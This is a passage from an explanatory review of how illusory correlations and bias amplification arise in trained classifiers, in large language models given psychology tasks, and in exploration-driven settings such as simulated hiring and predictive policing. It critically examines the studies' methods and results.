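Leino and colleagues identified a cause of bias that can operate even when both outcomes are equally common. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. When data are scarce, it gives too much weight to weak clues. If more of these clues point towards one outcome than towards the other, together they make the model predict that outcome too often. Adding training data reduced this bias. Removing selected weak clues also reduced it without lowering accuracy, which distinguishes it from the unavoidable kind.

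In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) controlled the association between group and class themselves. They divided photographs into two classes of objects and inverted the colours of some, so that inverted and normal photographs served as the two groups. Inversion had nothing to do with the objects, but they could make it more common in one class.

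Amplification was worst in models with too little capacity or too much regularisation. It fell as capacity grew, then rose again in the largest models. Hall and colleagues think that small models rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large models have enough capacity to use it alongside the object itself. Amplification was also strong early in training, when the networks had learned to detect inversion but not yet to recognise the objects. When the networks had to predict inversion instead, early training weakened the association. Very small training sets produced little amplification, probably because the networks had not learned the association at all, and beyond a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification.

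When the training data contained no association, there was no amplification. This result is weaker evidence about frequency-based illusory correlation than it seems, because the two groups were then the same size, and so were the two classes. People would have no unequal totals to judge from either.

### Large models and small groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger models can make errors on small groups worse, so underfitting is not the whole problem. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data without determining it. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, few of the men are blond, so a model can often guess a person's hair colour from their gender.

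Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair, giving extra weight to the rarer combinations of gender and hair colour. For each network, they recorded the error rate on the combination it classified worst. This rate was 25.6% for the smallest network and rose above 60% in networks large enough to classify every training photograph correctly, even though the average error over all groups fell. In these larger networks, blond men had the highest error.

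They think this happens because training favours solutions that require the network to memorise few cases. A network that relies on gender needs to memorise only the exceptions, such as the blond men. One that relies on hair colour must memorise every photograph in which the colour is hard to judge, and there may be more of those. In simulations with 3,000 cases, large models had this problem when 90% of the cases fitted the spurious pattern. When only half fitted it, large models did better than small ones even on the worst group.

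This is closer to a stereotype than underestimation is. The network treats being a man as evidence against having blond hair, even when the hair is visible in the picture. However, the association between gender and hair colour exists in the training data, and the network errs by relying on it when better evidence is available. Hamilton and Gifford's readers instead perceived an association that was absent from the statements they read.

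### Results from 2024 to 2026

These studies used networks that are small by current standards, but similar errors keep appearing. The closest recent parallel to underestimation is in *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied automatic marking of science answers written by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of their answers earned the top mark. On all five questions tested, the model widened the gap in the share of top marks between these pupils and the others. The increase was small, at 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9% of the existing gap. The model was BERT, which dates from 2018, and it was trained on about 1,400 answers per question, so the result is better evidence about common practice than about the newest models.

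Language-model agents can also rely on spurious features when choosing what to do. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned by trial and error when to search the web and when to run a program. During training, factual questions, which usually needed a search, came with a particular formatting cue. When the researchers later added the cue to a mathematics problem that required a program, the agent searched the web instead. The study did not involve social groups, but *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models can use gender or race in the same way and make systematic errors on minority subgroups.

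In image generators, amplification can come from the settings used to produce pictures, as well as from the training data and the model. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, changed only these settings and left the trained models unchanged. Some settings strengthened the associations in the training data and others weakened them.

Theory also suggests that scale alone will not remove the problem. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analysed linear models and a simplified kind of neural network. It compared the gap in error between two groups when they shared one model with the gap when each had its own. Sharing a model could widen the gap even when the groups were equally large, and some gaps remained however many parameters the model had. There could also be a best amount of regularisation or training time, consistent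 with Hall and colleagues' finding that both too little and too much capacity cause amplification. Real networks are more complicated, so some of their mechanisms may differ.

### Tuning, thresholds and weights

The easiest remedy is to choose a model's settings to limit underestimation. In preliminary tests for *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, this improved underestimation by only 2%. In *Using Pareto Simulated Annealing to Address Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) then made low underestimation a second goal of training, alongside accuracy averaged over the outcomes. They reported that this worked on one artificial dataset and two real ones.

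Minimising amplification and maximising accuracy can require different settings. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, amplification was lowest when regularisation was almost three times as strong as the level that gave the best accuracy. Measuring amplification also requires knowing each person's group, which developers may be unable or unwilling to record. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls the assumption that such labels are available common but unrealistic.

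Developers can also lower the probability threshold above which a classifier predicts the rare outcome. This identifies more of the rare cases without retraining, but it also produces more false alarms. If the developer lowers the threshold for one group only, two people with the same estimated probability can get different predictions.

Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted their system's predictions to bring the gender ratio for each activity closer to the ratio in the training data. This cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Yet the share of cooks labeled male rose only from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training data. The method also needs a whole batch of photographs, because each prediction depends on the batch's totals. Even if it fully succeeded, it would only restore the training ratio, which might itself be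 unfair.

Giving small groups more weight in training can help a small model, but it was not enough for Sagawa and colleagues' large models, which could memorise every training case whatever its weight. Discarding photographs until all four combinations of gender and hair colour were equally common worked much better. A large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, both lower than those of the small network trained with weighting. But this left only 3.4% of the training data, and where the smallest group has a few dozen cases, the method would leave almost nothing to learn from.

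### Adding minority cases

Developers can also add cases instead of discarding them. The best-known method, SMOTE, creates artificial cases of the rare outcome by blending two similar real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on such methods. Papers proposing a new variant usually reported that it beat SMOTE, but independent studies found that the benefits shrink with strong models and well-chosen thresholds.

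Rebalancing also distorts the estimated probabilities. Suppose 4% of patients have a disease and a developer rebalances the data so that half of the training cases have it. The odds of disease in the training data rise from 4:96 to 1:1, a factor of 24. A model that learns these data perfectly will multiply every patient's odds by 24 and so overstate everyone's risk, reporting a real risk of 1% as about 20% and a real risk of 4% as 50%.

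*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of rebalancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None made the models better at ranking patients by risk, and all generally made the probabilities less accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that logistic regression models strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome after rebalancing. It gives the example of doctors sending patients to specialised surgery too quickly because a model exaggerates the risk of cancer.

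If the developer has only reduced the number of common cases by some factor, discarding them at random, dividing the predicted odds of the rare outcome by the same factor can correct the probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that this correction fails for SMOTE, because the artificial cases also change what the rare outcome looks like in the training data. The damage grew as the researchers added more artificial cases.

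Adding cases for one group can overcorrect. One method in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* copies successful majority applicants and relabels them as members of the minority. Doubling the number of successful minority applicants gave underestimation scores from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on how unbalanced the data were. At 3.3, the classifier predicts success for the minority more than three times as often as it occurs, an error in the same direction as people's. Choosing the number of copies by testing on held-back data brought the score close to 1 in one experiment, but on the census data the method still overestimated minority success by about 10%.

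Wang and colleagues tried several ways of adding top-scoring answers by English learners, 20 at a time. On the question with the most amplification, duplicating existing answers increased it by 28% and paraphrasing them increased it by 43%. Adding 20 more real answers did not help either. Their own method uses a language model to rewrite other pupils' top answers in the style of English learners. It reduced amplification on four of the five questions, in one case from 1.35 percentage points to 0.5, with little change in accuracy. The method assumes that what a pupil knows can be separated from how the pupil writes, which is more plausible for short science answers than for essays.

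## Language models given the human tasks

Classifiers learn about groups from labelled training cases. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also use new evidence included in a question, so researchers can give it the same kind of statements that Hamilton and Gifford's readers saw. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* and compared them with about 100 people per task.

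### Animal communities and companies

Mai and colleagues kept the counts of 18, 8, 9 and 4 but described animals from two communities instead of people. In group A, for example, a squirrel shared his winter nuts with an elderly turtle, and a skunk stole a berry from the market. After reading the 39 statements in random order, participants chose which group they would like a teammate from. The researchers asked them to form a general impression and told them that no answer was right or wrong.

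In a second task, participants read 36 statements about two companies and chose which company's stock to buy. One company had 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements, and the other had 8 and 4. Mai and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times, using a setting that lets the answers vary. The table shows how often people and models chose the group or company with fewer statements.

| | Minority community | Smaller company |
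|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% |
| Average of the models | 15% | 31% |

All nine models chose the minority community significantly less than half the time. In the company results, six models chose the larger company more often than chance would explain, two chose each company about equally often, and Gemma chose the smaller one two-thirds of the time.

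Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question weakened the preference but did not remove it. The models' average rose to about 26% for the minority community and 34% for the smaller company. Asking them to answer as a child, an elderly person or a college graduate, among other roles, never brought the average for the community task up to the human figure of 46%.

### What a forced choice measures

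The choices alone can't establish Mai and colleagues' conclusion that the models perceive false patterns more strongly than people do. Both groups behaved well 69% of the time, so a participant who noticed this would have no reason to prefer either group or to alternate between them. Always choosing one group would be as sensible as choosing at random, and under the rule of succession, always choosing the majority group is very slightly better.

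A forced choice measures how consistently a participant prefers one side, which depends on noise as well as on the size of the perceived difference. Suppose a model's impression favours the majority by one percentage point on average and varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The model will choose the minority about 16% of the time. The rate is the same if the average difference and the standard deviation are both ten points. The models' 15% could therefore reflect a tiny perceived difference or a large one.

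The models' answers are likely to be less noisy than people's, because a hundred answers from one model are more like a hundred answers from one person than answers from a hundred people with different tastes. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which compared models' and people's judgments about gender and occupation, found that the models' responses lacked variation. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which models taking psychological tests often showed larger effects than people, and significant effects where the original studies had found none.

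The human comparison is weak too. People's 46% in the community task does not differ significantly from half, so there was no reliable human illusory correlation for the models to exceed. With 99 valid answers, the study could easily have missed a preference as small as the one in Van Dessel and colleagues' experiments. Participants could also read at their own pace, which may have reduced the effect if it depends on how well people remember the statements. Earlier experiments usually showed each statement for a few seconds.

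Unlike Hamilton and Gifford, Mai and colleagues did not ask for frequency estimates or run a version in which bad acts were more common than good ones. A model that prefers the group with more statements, or with more good statements, would produce the same results in the community task without associating the minority with bad behaviour.

The models' written explanations point towards this simpler rule. Mai and colleagues classified explanations from three open models and found that the explanations often treated a larger number of good statements as a sign of a better group, although here that number reflects only the size of the groups. However, a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

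Even a tiny perceived difference between groups can do harm if it leads to consistent choices, as with the employer who always hires from the group they estimate to be better. The model in this task reads a fixed list, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that a model that chooses whom to sample can also form new biases.

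### When the larger group is slightly worse

Mai and colleagues ran three controls on four of the models. The first gave both groups the same number of statements and the same share of good acts. The second kept a majority and a minority but made the majority slightly worse, with 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, while the minority had 9 and 4. The third gave the groups equal numbers of statements but made one clearly worse, with 7 good acts and 6 bad ones, while the other had 9 and 4. The table shows the results for the animal communities. The first three columns give the share of choices for the minority (or, with equal numbers, for the group that had been the minority), and the last column gives the share for the worse group.

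| | Standard task | Equal numbers, equal rates | Majority larger but slightly worse | Equal numbers, one group worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 41% | 31% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 48% | 35% | 39% |

When both groups had the same number of statements, all four models preferred the group with the higher share of good acts. But the number of statements mattered more. In every model, doubling it for one group, with no difference in behaviour, produced a stronger preference than a difference of 15 percentage points in the share of good acts did.

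The best evidence of an error comes from the control in which the majority was slightly worse than the minority. Good acts made up 67% of the majority's acts and 69% of the minority's. The rule of succession also favours the minority, by 0.667 to 0.654, so it no longer justifies a preference for the majority. Yet all four models chose the majority community most of the time, and three of the four chose the larger company in the equivalent test.

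Even so, the true gap is only about 2.6 percentage points, and a reasoner with a stronger default could still favour the majority. If the default is one half and counts as six cases instead of two, the estimates are 19/30, or 0.633, for the majority and 12/19, or 0.632, for the minority. A test with a wider gap would weaken this defence.

The equal-numbers control also shows that part of the preference does not depend on group size. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still significantly favoured the group that had been the majority when both groups had 13 statements. Perhaps its statements were more appealing, or perhaps the models were biased towards the letter A. In the printed prompts, A is the larger community but B is the larger company, so a bias towards A would strengthen the effect in the community task and weaken it in the company task. Mai and colleagues shuffled the statements but do not describe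 swapping the letters.

Making the majority larger but slightly worse lowered the minority's share by 10 to 24 percentage points in the community task, compared with the equal-numbers control. In the company task, the drop was only 2 to 8 points, and all four drops could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time whether it had half as many statements as the larger one or the same number. The effect of volume is therefore well supported for the animal communities but doubtful for the companies.

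Hamilton and Gifford's experiment may also be described in the models' training data. Across 41,904 trials of classic psychological tests, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and that one sentence assigning the model a character could erase, weaken or reverse an effect. Replacing the people with animals makes recognition less likely, but the counts were still those of the original experiment.

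### Reminders and internal features

Mai and colleagues tried to correct three of the open models by placing a reminder before the statements. They told each model to label every statement as positive or negative, calculate the proportion of positive ones in each group and choose the group with the higher proportion. The reminder also included an example in which groups of different sizes were equally good.

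| Share choosing the minority community | Original | With reminder | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 24% | 32% |

The reminder almost gives away the answer, yet two of the three models still chose the majority about three times in four. It also doesn't cover the case where the proportions are equal, as they were here. DeepSeek's 50% could mean that it calculated the proportions correctly and then picked at random, or that it miscounted in both directions equally often. Researchers would have to check the proportions it calculated to tell which.

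Mai and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the reminder changed inside the models. These are separate programs that break down a model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are strongly active at any point. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it most. GPT-4o suggested a category for each feature, and human experts made the final decision. The categories included good behaviour, bad behaviour and the names of the animals.

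Before the reminder, the features for good behaviour were more than twice as active as those for bad behaviour. With the reminder, the features for bad behaviour became 9% to 17% more active, depending on the model. Mai and colleagues suggest that the models give too much weight to frequent good acts and associate them with the majority.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The statements describe 27 good acts and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25, so a ratio above 2 is roughly what a model would produce if it weighted every statement equally. The reminder also contains the words "harmful", "careless" and "irresponsible", which could activate the features for bad behaviour. Mai and colleagues tested an irrelevant reminder of about the same length, which had smaller or inconsistent effects, but it did not contain those words. A better comparison would mention bad behaviour without explaining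 how to compare the groups.

Steering changes a model's internal activity directly. Mai and colleagues took the ten features that the reminder had changed most and added a small amount of the same change while the model wrote its answer. This raised the minority's share by 18 to 29 percentage points, more than the reminder did, and changed the answers' quality ratings by only about 5%.

The steering controls, run on Llama, make the result harder to interpret. Changing ten features picked at random raised the minority's share from 17% to 29%, while changing the selected features raised it to 35%. With about 100 answers per condition, that six-point gap could easily be chance. Reversing the selected change should have strengthened the preference for the majority, but the minority's share was 19%, and 37 of the 100 answers were unusable. However, adding a random pattern of the same strength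 had no effect, so steering does more than disrupt the model. It can weaken the preference, but there is little evidence that the selected features cause it.

### False causes in headlines and medical records

Researchers had already tested language models for the causal illusion, the error that Barberia and colleagues studied in people. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) asked three models to write a catchy news headline for each of 100 research abstracts about coincidental correlations, such as the one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. GPT-4o-Mini presented the relationship as causal in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often, at a rate close to the 22% that an earlier study had found in human-written press releases.

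All three models, which date from 2024, wrote more causal headlines when the user mistakenly described the relationship as causal, and GPT-4o-Mini's rate rose most. The task provides little evidence about the models' beliefs, because journalists exaggerate in headlines to attract readers and the instructions asked the models to do the same. The task also did not test for illusory correlation, because the correlations were present in the data.

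*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same three models on data with no association. The models received 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing whether each patient had taken a treatment and whether the patient had recovered. Patients were equally likely to recover with or without the treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-Mini's average rating was 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33.1. Gemini correctly answered zero about a fifth of the time, Claude less than 5% of the time and GPT-4o-Mini never.

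The treatments included real drugs such as paracetamol, alternative therapies, invented drugs such as "Glimber" and some labelled only with letters. If the models' ratings had depended on prior information about particular drugs, they should have been lower for the unfamiliar ones, but they were if anything slightly higher. The ratings may still have reflected a general assumption that medicines work, as the students' ratings in Barberia and colleagues' experiment probably did. Those students' average ratings of a useless drug, 44 and 55, fell within the models' range, but the students saw one patient at a time, while the models were given a complete list.

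The response format may have raised the models' ratings. The scale labelled 50 as "quite effective" and so had no label for a weak effect. The instructions also required a number without any explanation, which kept the models from writing out the two recovery rates and comparing them. Since the correct answer was at the end of the scale, any tendency to avoid extreme numbers would count as an illusion. The average ratings are therefore a poor measure of how well a model can judge a table when it can write out its calculations.

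Language models can also report a pattern that isn't there when the question presupposes one. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in short series of numbers, some of them random. Only 26.8% of the answers about random series were acceptable, meaning they gave a rule that fitted or said the series was random. When the researchers told the models that they could call a series random, the average share of acceptable answers rose to 78.0%.

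OpenAI's o3, a step-by-step reasoning model, improved from 52% to 94%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 30%. Without the added sentence, o3 often proposed rules that it rejected when Ishikawa and colleagues had it grade the answers. Much of the apparent pattern-finding therefore came from the models being asked for a pattern. The same may be true of the choice between animal communities, because participants had to pick one and Mai and colleagues excluded answers that did not. Allowing the answer "no difference" would show how much of the preference comes from forcing a choice.

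### Stereotypes and simulated people

The tests described so far use groups and drugs about which a model should have few specific expectations. Other studies test for illusory correlations that arise from expectations. Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Chart, Different Story*, collected 820 charts that gave no information about social groups and showed them to 12 models that can interpret images. The models could assign each chart to one of two groups, such as low-income or high-income people, or decline to choose.

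The right answer was to decline, since nothing in the charts identified a group. GPT-4o chose low-income people for 87% of charts showing a negative trend and 59% of those showing a positive one. This was an error in reading the charts, much like the one the students made when they reported the expected links between handwriting and personality in casebooks that contained none. It might be a reasonable guess if the question were about the world, since low-income people do have worse outcomes in many areas of life.

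Naming a group also changed how models described the same chart. GPT-4o called a fall in youth unemployment a "substantial improvement" when the prompt was about White youth, but described a "lack of meaningful progress" when the prompt was about Black youth. Rahman and colleagues reduced such differences by hiding the group's name until the model had described the chart. For GPT-4o, the average difference between descriptions for different races fell from 0.15 to 0.06, where zero means that two descriptions have the same meaning. Part of this improvement was built into the method, because a final step compared the two descriptions and rewrote them if the chart did not support the difference.

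Models also exaggerate real associations when they stand in for people in surveys, which in a person would count as an illusory correlation. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the simulated answers.

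Language models that exaggerate familiar links may also neglect less familiar ones, as in the Chapmans' clinical studies. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found that the link between believing misinformation and sharing it was much stronger among simulated respondents than real ones. The simulations also exaggerated the influence of well-documented attitudes, while the influence of social networks was weaker or less stable than in real data.

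A model with prior expectations can still learn from evidence that contradicts them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested this with prediction problems based on formulas from physics. In every example, two quantities had equal values, so the examples could not show which quantity played which role in the formula. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, relied on the quantities' names, and swapping the names reversed their predictions. As Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples. Four of the five models combined names and examples in a way consistent with Bayes' rule.

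King and Koehler's students, by contrast, hardly changed their view of fast writers when the casebook contradicted it. This does not show that models set stereotypes aside better than people do, because Ma and colleagues used scientific quantities while the students judged personalities. A direct test would give models the handwriting casebooks, or similar records about social groups, and vary how strongly the evidence contradicts the stereotype.

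## Learners that choose or inherit their evidence

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which statements, patients or drawings the people and models saw. Outside the laboratory, people often choose whom to deal with, and each choice affects what they can learn next. They also learn from judgments that other people or machines have already made. Either can create a false association, even when the learner counts every case correctly.

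### Bad first impressions that last

People tend to avoid a group after a bad experience with one of its members. If the experience was unusual, they may never find out, because they have stopped collecting evidence. An overly good first impression is less likely to last, because people keep meeting members of the group and those later meetings correct it. Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the hot-stove effect.

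Suppose three quarters of the people in each of a town's two groups are friendly. A newcomer works with the majority and can't avoid them, so after ten meetings the newcomer has found 75% of them friendly on average. The newcomer also meets one member of the minority, and meets nine more only if the first is friendly. A quarter of newcomers have a bad first meeting and conclude that 0% of the minority is friendly. The rest find an average of 7.75 friendly people in ten. Averaged over all newcomers, the estimate for the minority is

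0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.58

The perceived Δp is therefore 0.17, although the true value is zero. The rule of succession would raise the estimate after one bad meeting from 0% to 33%, but the average estimates would still differ, at 71% for the majority and 63% for the minority.

If newcomers could avoid both groups in this way, there would be no average bias against either. But 37.5% of newcomers would have a bad first meeting with one group and a good one with the other, and would end up with very different opinions of the two groups.

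Le Mens and Denrell (2011) showed that people can make biased judgments even when they process their evidence perfectly and know how they got it. Someone who stopped after one bad meeting can recognize that their estimate is uncertain without knowing what the next nine people would have been like.

Denrell and Le Mens (2011), in *Seeking Positive Experiences Can Produce Illusory Correlations*, applied the idea to the separate qualities of a single person or thing. Suppose you judge colleagues on warmth and competence, and spend time with those whose average is high. If you underestimate only a colleague's warmth, you still spend time with them because of their competence, and you correct the mistake. If you underestimate both, you stay away and both mistakes remain. Across many colleagues, low estimates of warmth will go with low estimates of competence, even if the two qualities are unrelated.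 If you insist on both qualities, one low estimate is enough to keep you away, and the false correlation can be negative. Denrell and Le Mens offer this mechanism as an explanation of the halo effect, in which people who seem good in one respect seem good in others, and of bias against outsiders.

### Four equally helpful groups

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) tested whether people form stereotypes just by choosing whom to deal with. They first simulated 50 players who each asked for help 40 times. On each round, the player chose one of four groups, all of which helped 90% of the time.

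The simulated players used Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing trying new options against using known ones. For each group, the program keeps a distribution of plausible rates of helping. It draws one rate at random from each distribution and picks the group with the highest draw. The average of each distribution is the rule of succession's estimate, so a group starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.67 after one success and 0.75 after two. The program is therefore more likely to pick a group again if it helps early. The players soon concentrated on one group and underestimated the others, whose estimates had stayed closer to 0.50.

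The program's initial prediction affects the result, as it did in the simulations of the 39 statements. A program that initially predicted that everyone would help would lower its estimate for a group after the first refusal and try another group.

The researchers then had 399 people play the game online, in eight versions. Players met members of four fictional groups and earned a cent whenever one helped them. In the version that matched the main simulation, players chose their favourite group about 22 times out of 40 and their least favourite about five times. In another version, the program assigned players ten partners from each group at random. A second experiment with 2,005 people repeated both versions and added one in which people watched an earlier player's choices and results.

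Afterwards the players estimated how often out of 100 each group would help. The correct answer was always 90.

| | Favourite group | Second | Third | Least favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, chose partners | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| Experiment 1, random partners | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |
| Experiment 2, chose partners | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Experiment 2, watched another player | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
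| Experiment 2, random partners | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

Ranking the groups separately for each person produces some gap between the top and bottom groups even if people's errors are random, which may be why a gap also appears with random partners. The effect of choosing partners is the difference between the gap with chosen partners and the gap with random ones. In the first experiment, the gap was 44 points for people who chose their partners and 17 for people with random partners. In the larger second experiment, the gaps were 32 and 22 points, so random assignment removed only about a third of the gap.

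People who watched someone else's choices saw the groups as differing at least as much as people who chose for themselves did, so the feeling of being in control can't explain the effect. Much like Hamilton and Gifford's readers, the watchers saw many cases from one group, few from the others and mostly good outcomes. A person who keeps returning to one group makes it the majority in their own evidence, even when all the groups are equally large.

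The group that benefits depends on early luck, so different players end up with different favourites. The experiment can explain how one person forms a false stereotype, but not why a whole society shares the same one.

### Language models as hiring managers

In a later version of the game, from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, people filled jobs in Toma City. Wu and colleagues gave the same task to language models. On each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and one applicant from each group, hired one of the applicants and learned whether the hire succeeded. The twenty kinds of job fell into four types, including jobs that people associate with both warmth and competence (such as doctor) and jobs they associate with neither (such as janitor). Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

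Wu and colleagues measured how strongly a model steered each group into particular types of job. If p is the share of a group's hires in one type, their stratification index is

index = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p log₂ p)

The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group gets only one type. A group whose hires are split equally between two types contributes 1. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because ten or so hires per group rarely divide evenly.

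People scored 0.84, while the seven leading models in the study averaged 1.39 and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. The models were current in 2025 and are now outdated, but within each family the newer and larger ones scored higher. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without written reasoning.

The preferences mostly changed from one run to the next, which suggests that the models formed them during the game rather than in training. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered without written reasoning, it scored 1.79, but its assignments were also the most consistent across runs, so the groups' names or order may have influenced those assignments.

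The index measures whom the models hired, not what they believed about the groups. A model that hires a Tufa as a doctor, succeeds and repeats the choice loses nothing, since no other choice is more likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models stratify more because they make more precise inferences from past outcomes. When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, so that most first choices failed, the models generally tried more options. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 with written reasoning but stayed at 1.23 without it.

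Knowing more about each applicant also helped. In a related task about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

### When choosing helps

Letting people choose what they observe can also make their judgments more accurate. In the share-trading experiment described earlier, people watched a fixed series of results and came to prefer the share that gained less often. Bott and Meiser ran further experiments in which people chose what to observe.

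In one experiment, 38 people saw the fixed series and 38 chose both the time of day and the share on each of 68 trials. At the time of day when gains were common, the worse share gained 62.5% of the time and the better one 80%. People who had seen the fixed series chose the worse share in 68% of their trades, compared with 28% for those who had sampled freely. The free samplers estimated the chance of a gain at 50% for the worse share and 68% for the better one. When losses were common, neither group had a clear preference.

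When gains were common, people who sampled freely were still more likely to choose a share the more often they had sampled it, whether or not it was the better one. But people also tended to sample a share again after it had gained, so most of them sampled the better share more, and judging from the totals gave them the right answer.

This result probably differs from that of the Toma City game mainly because one share really was better. Repeating choices that have worked tends to lead to the best option when options differ in quality, but it leads to an arbitrary favourite when they are equally good. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths found the same contrast within their own game. When the groups helped at rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, people identified the best group fairly well, although their impressions of the group they dealt with least were still inaccurate.

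The experiments also differed in payment, though this seems to matter less. The share-trading experiment paid nothing for the observations themselves, while every choice in Toma City could earn money. In a later experiment, Bott paid people for each observation, and they still chose the better share more often when gains were common. Kasper, Fiedler and colleagues removed the rewards in *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies* and found that a false preference between two equally good options could persist. Their 203 participants tested the belief that an option was good by trying that option, which does not reveal that the other is just as good.

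Letting learners choose some of their evidence is not enough to prevent errors if they can't choose the relevant part. In Bott and Meiser's study, people who could pick only the time of day chose the worse share in 67% of trades when gains were common, about the same as people who had seen a fixed series (65%).

### Predictive policing in models and in use

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers then record more crime where they patrol, and the programs can use those records in their next predictions.

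Suppose a city sends six of its ten patrols to district A and four to district B, and a patrol finds a crime half the time in either district. The records will show three crimes in A and two in B. If the city divides each day's patrols in proportion to the previous day's records, it will keep sending six to A and four to B, even though the districts are equally safe.

A small real difference makes the problem worse. If patrols find a crime 55% of the time in A and 50% in B, the ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 24 rounds, A gets about 94% of them. In this example, the city can correct its mistake by comparing rates instead of raw counts, because dividing the recorded crimes by the number of patrols gives 0.55 and 0.50 again.

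Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a loop of this kind occurs in a more general mathematical model. They also showed how to adjust the program's input data so that it learns the true crime rates. Without this adjustment, including crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols in the same way, weakened the loop but did not remove it.

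In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of the PredPol program on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It recommended sending patrols mainly to neighbourhoods with many Black or poor residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city. This was a simulation using real records, and no officer acted on the recommendations.

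Later accounts sometimes treat such loops as a known effect of deployed systems. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), for example, describes new arrests becoming training data and increasing the policing of disadvantaged neighbourhoods. This is plausible, but observing it would require a real department's records over several rounds of prediction and a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols.

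The best-known field evidence does not provide this. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers received patrol maps from a program on some days and from human analysts on others. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two conditions. But the analysts also relied on past crime records, so they and the program could have shared the same bias. Since both conditions were used in the same areas on alternating days, arrests made under one would also have entered the records used for the other.

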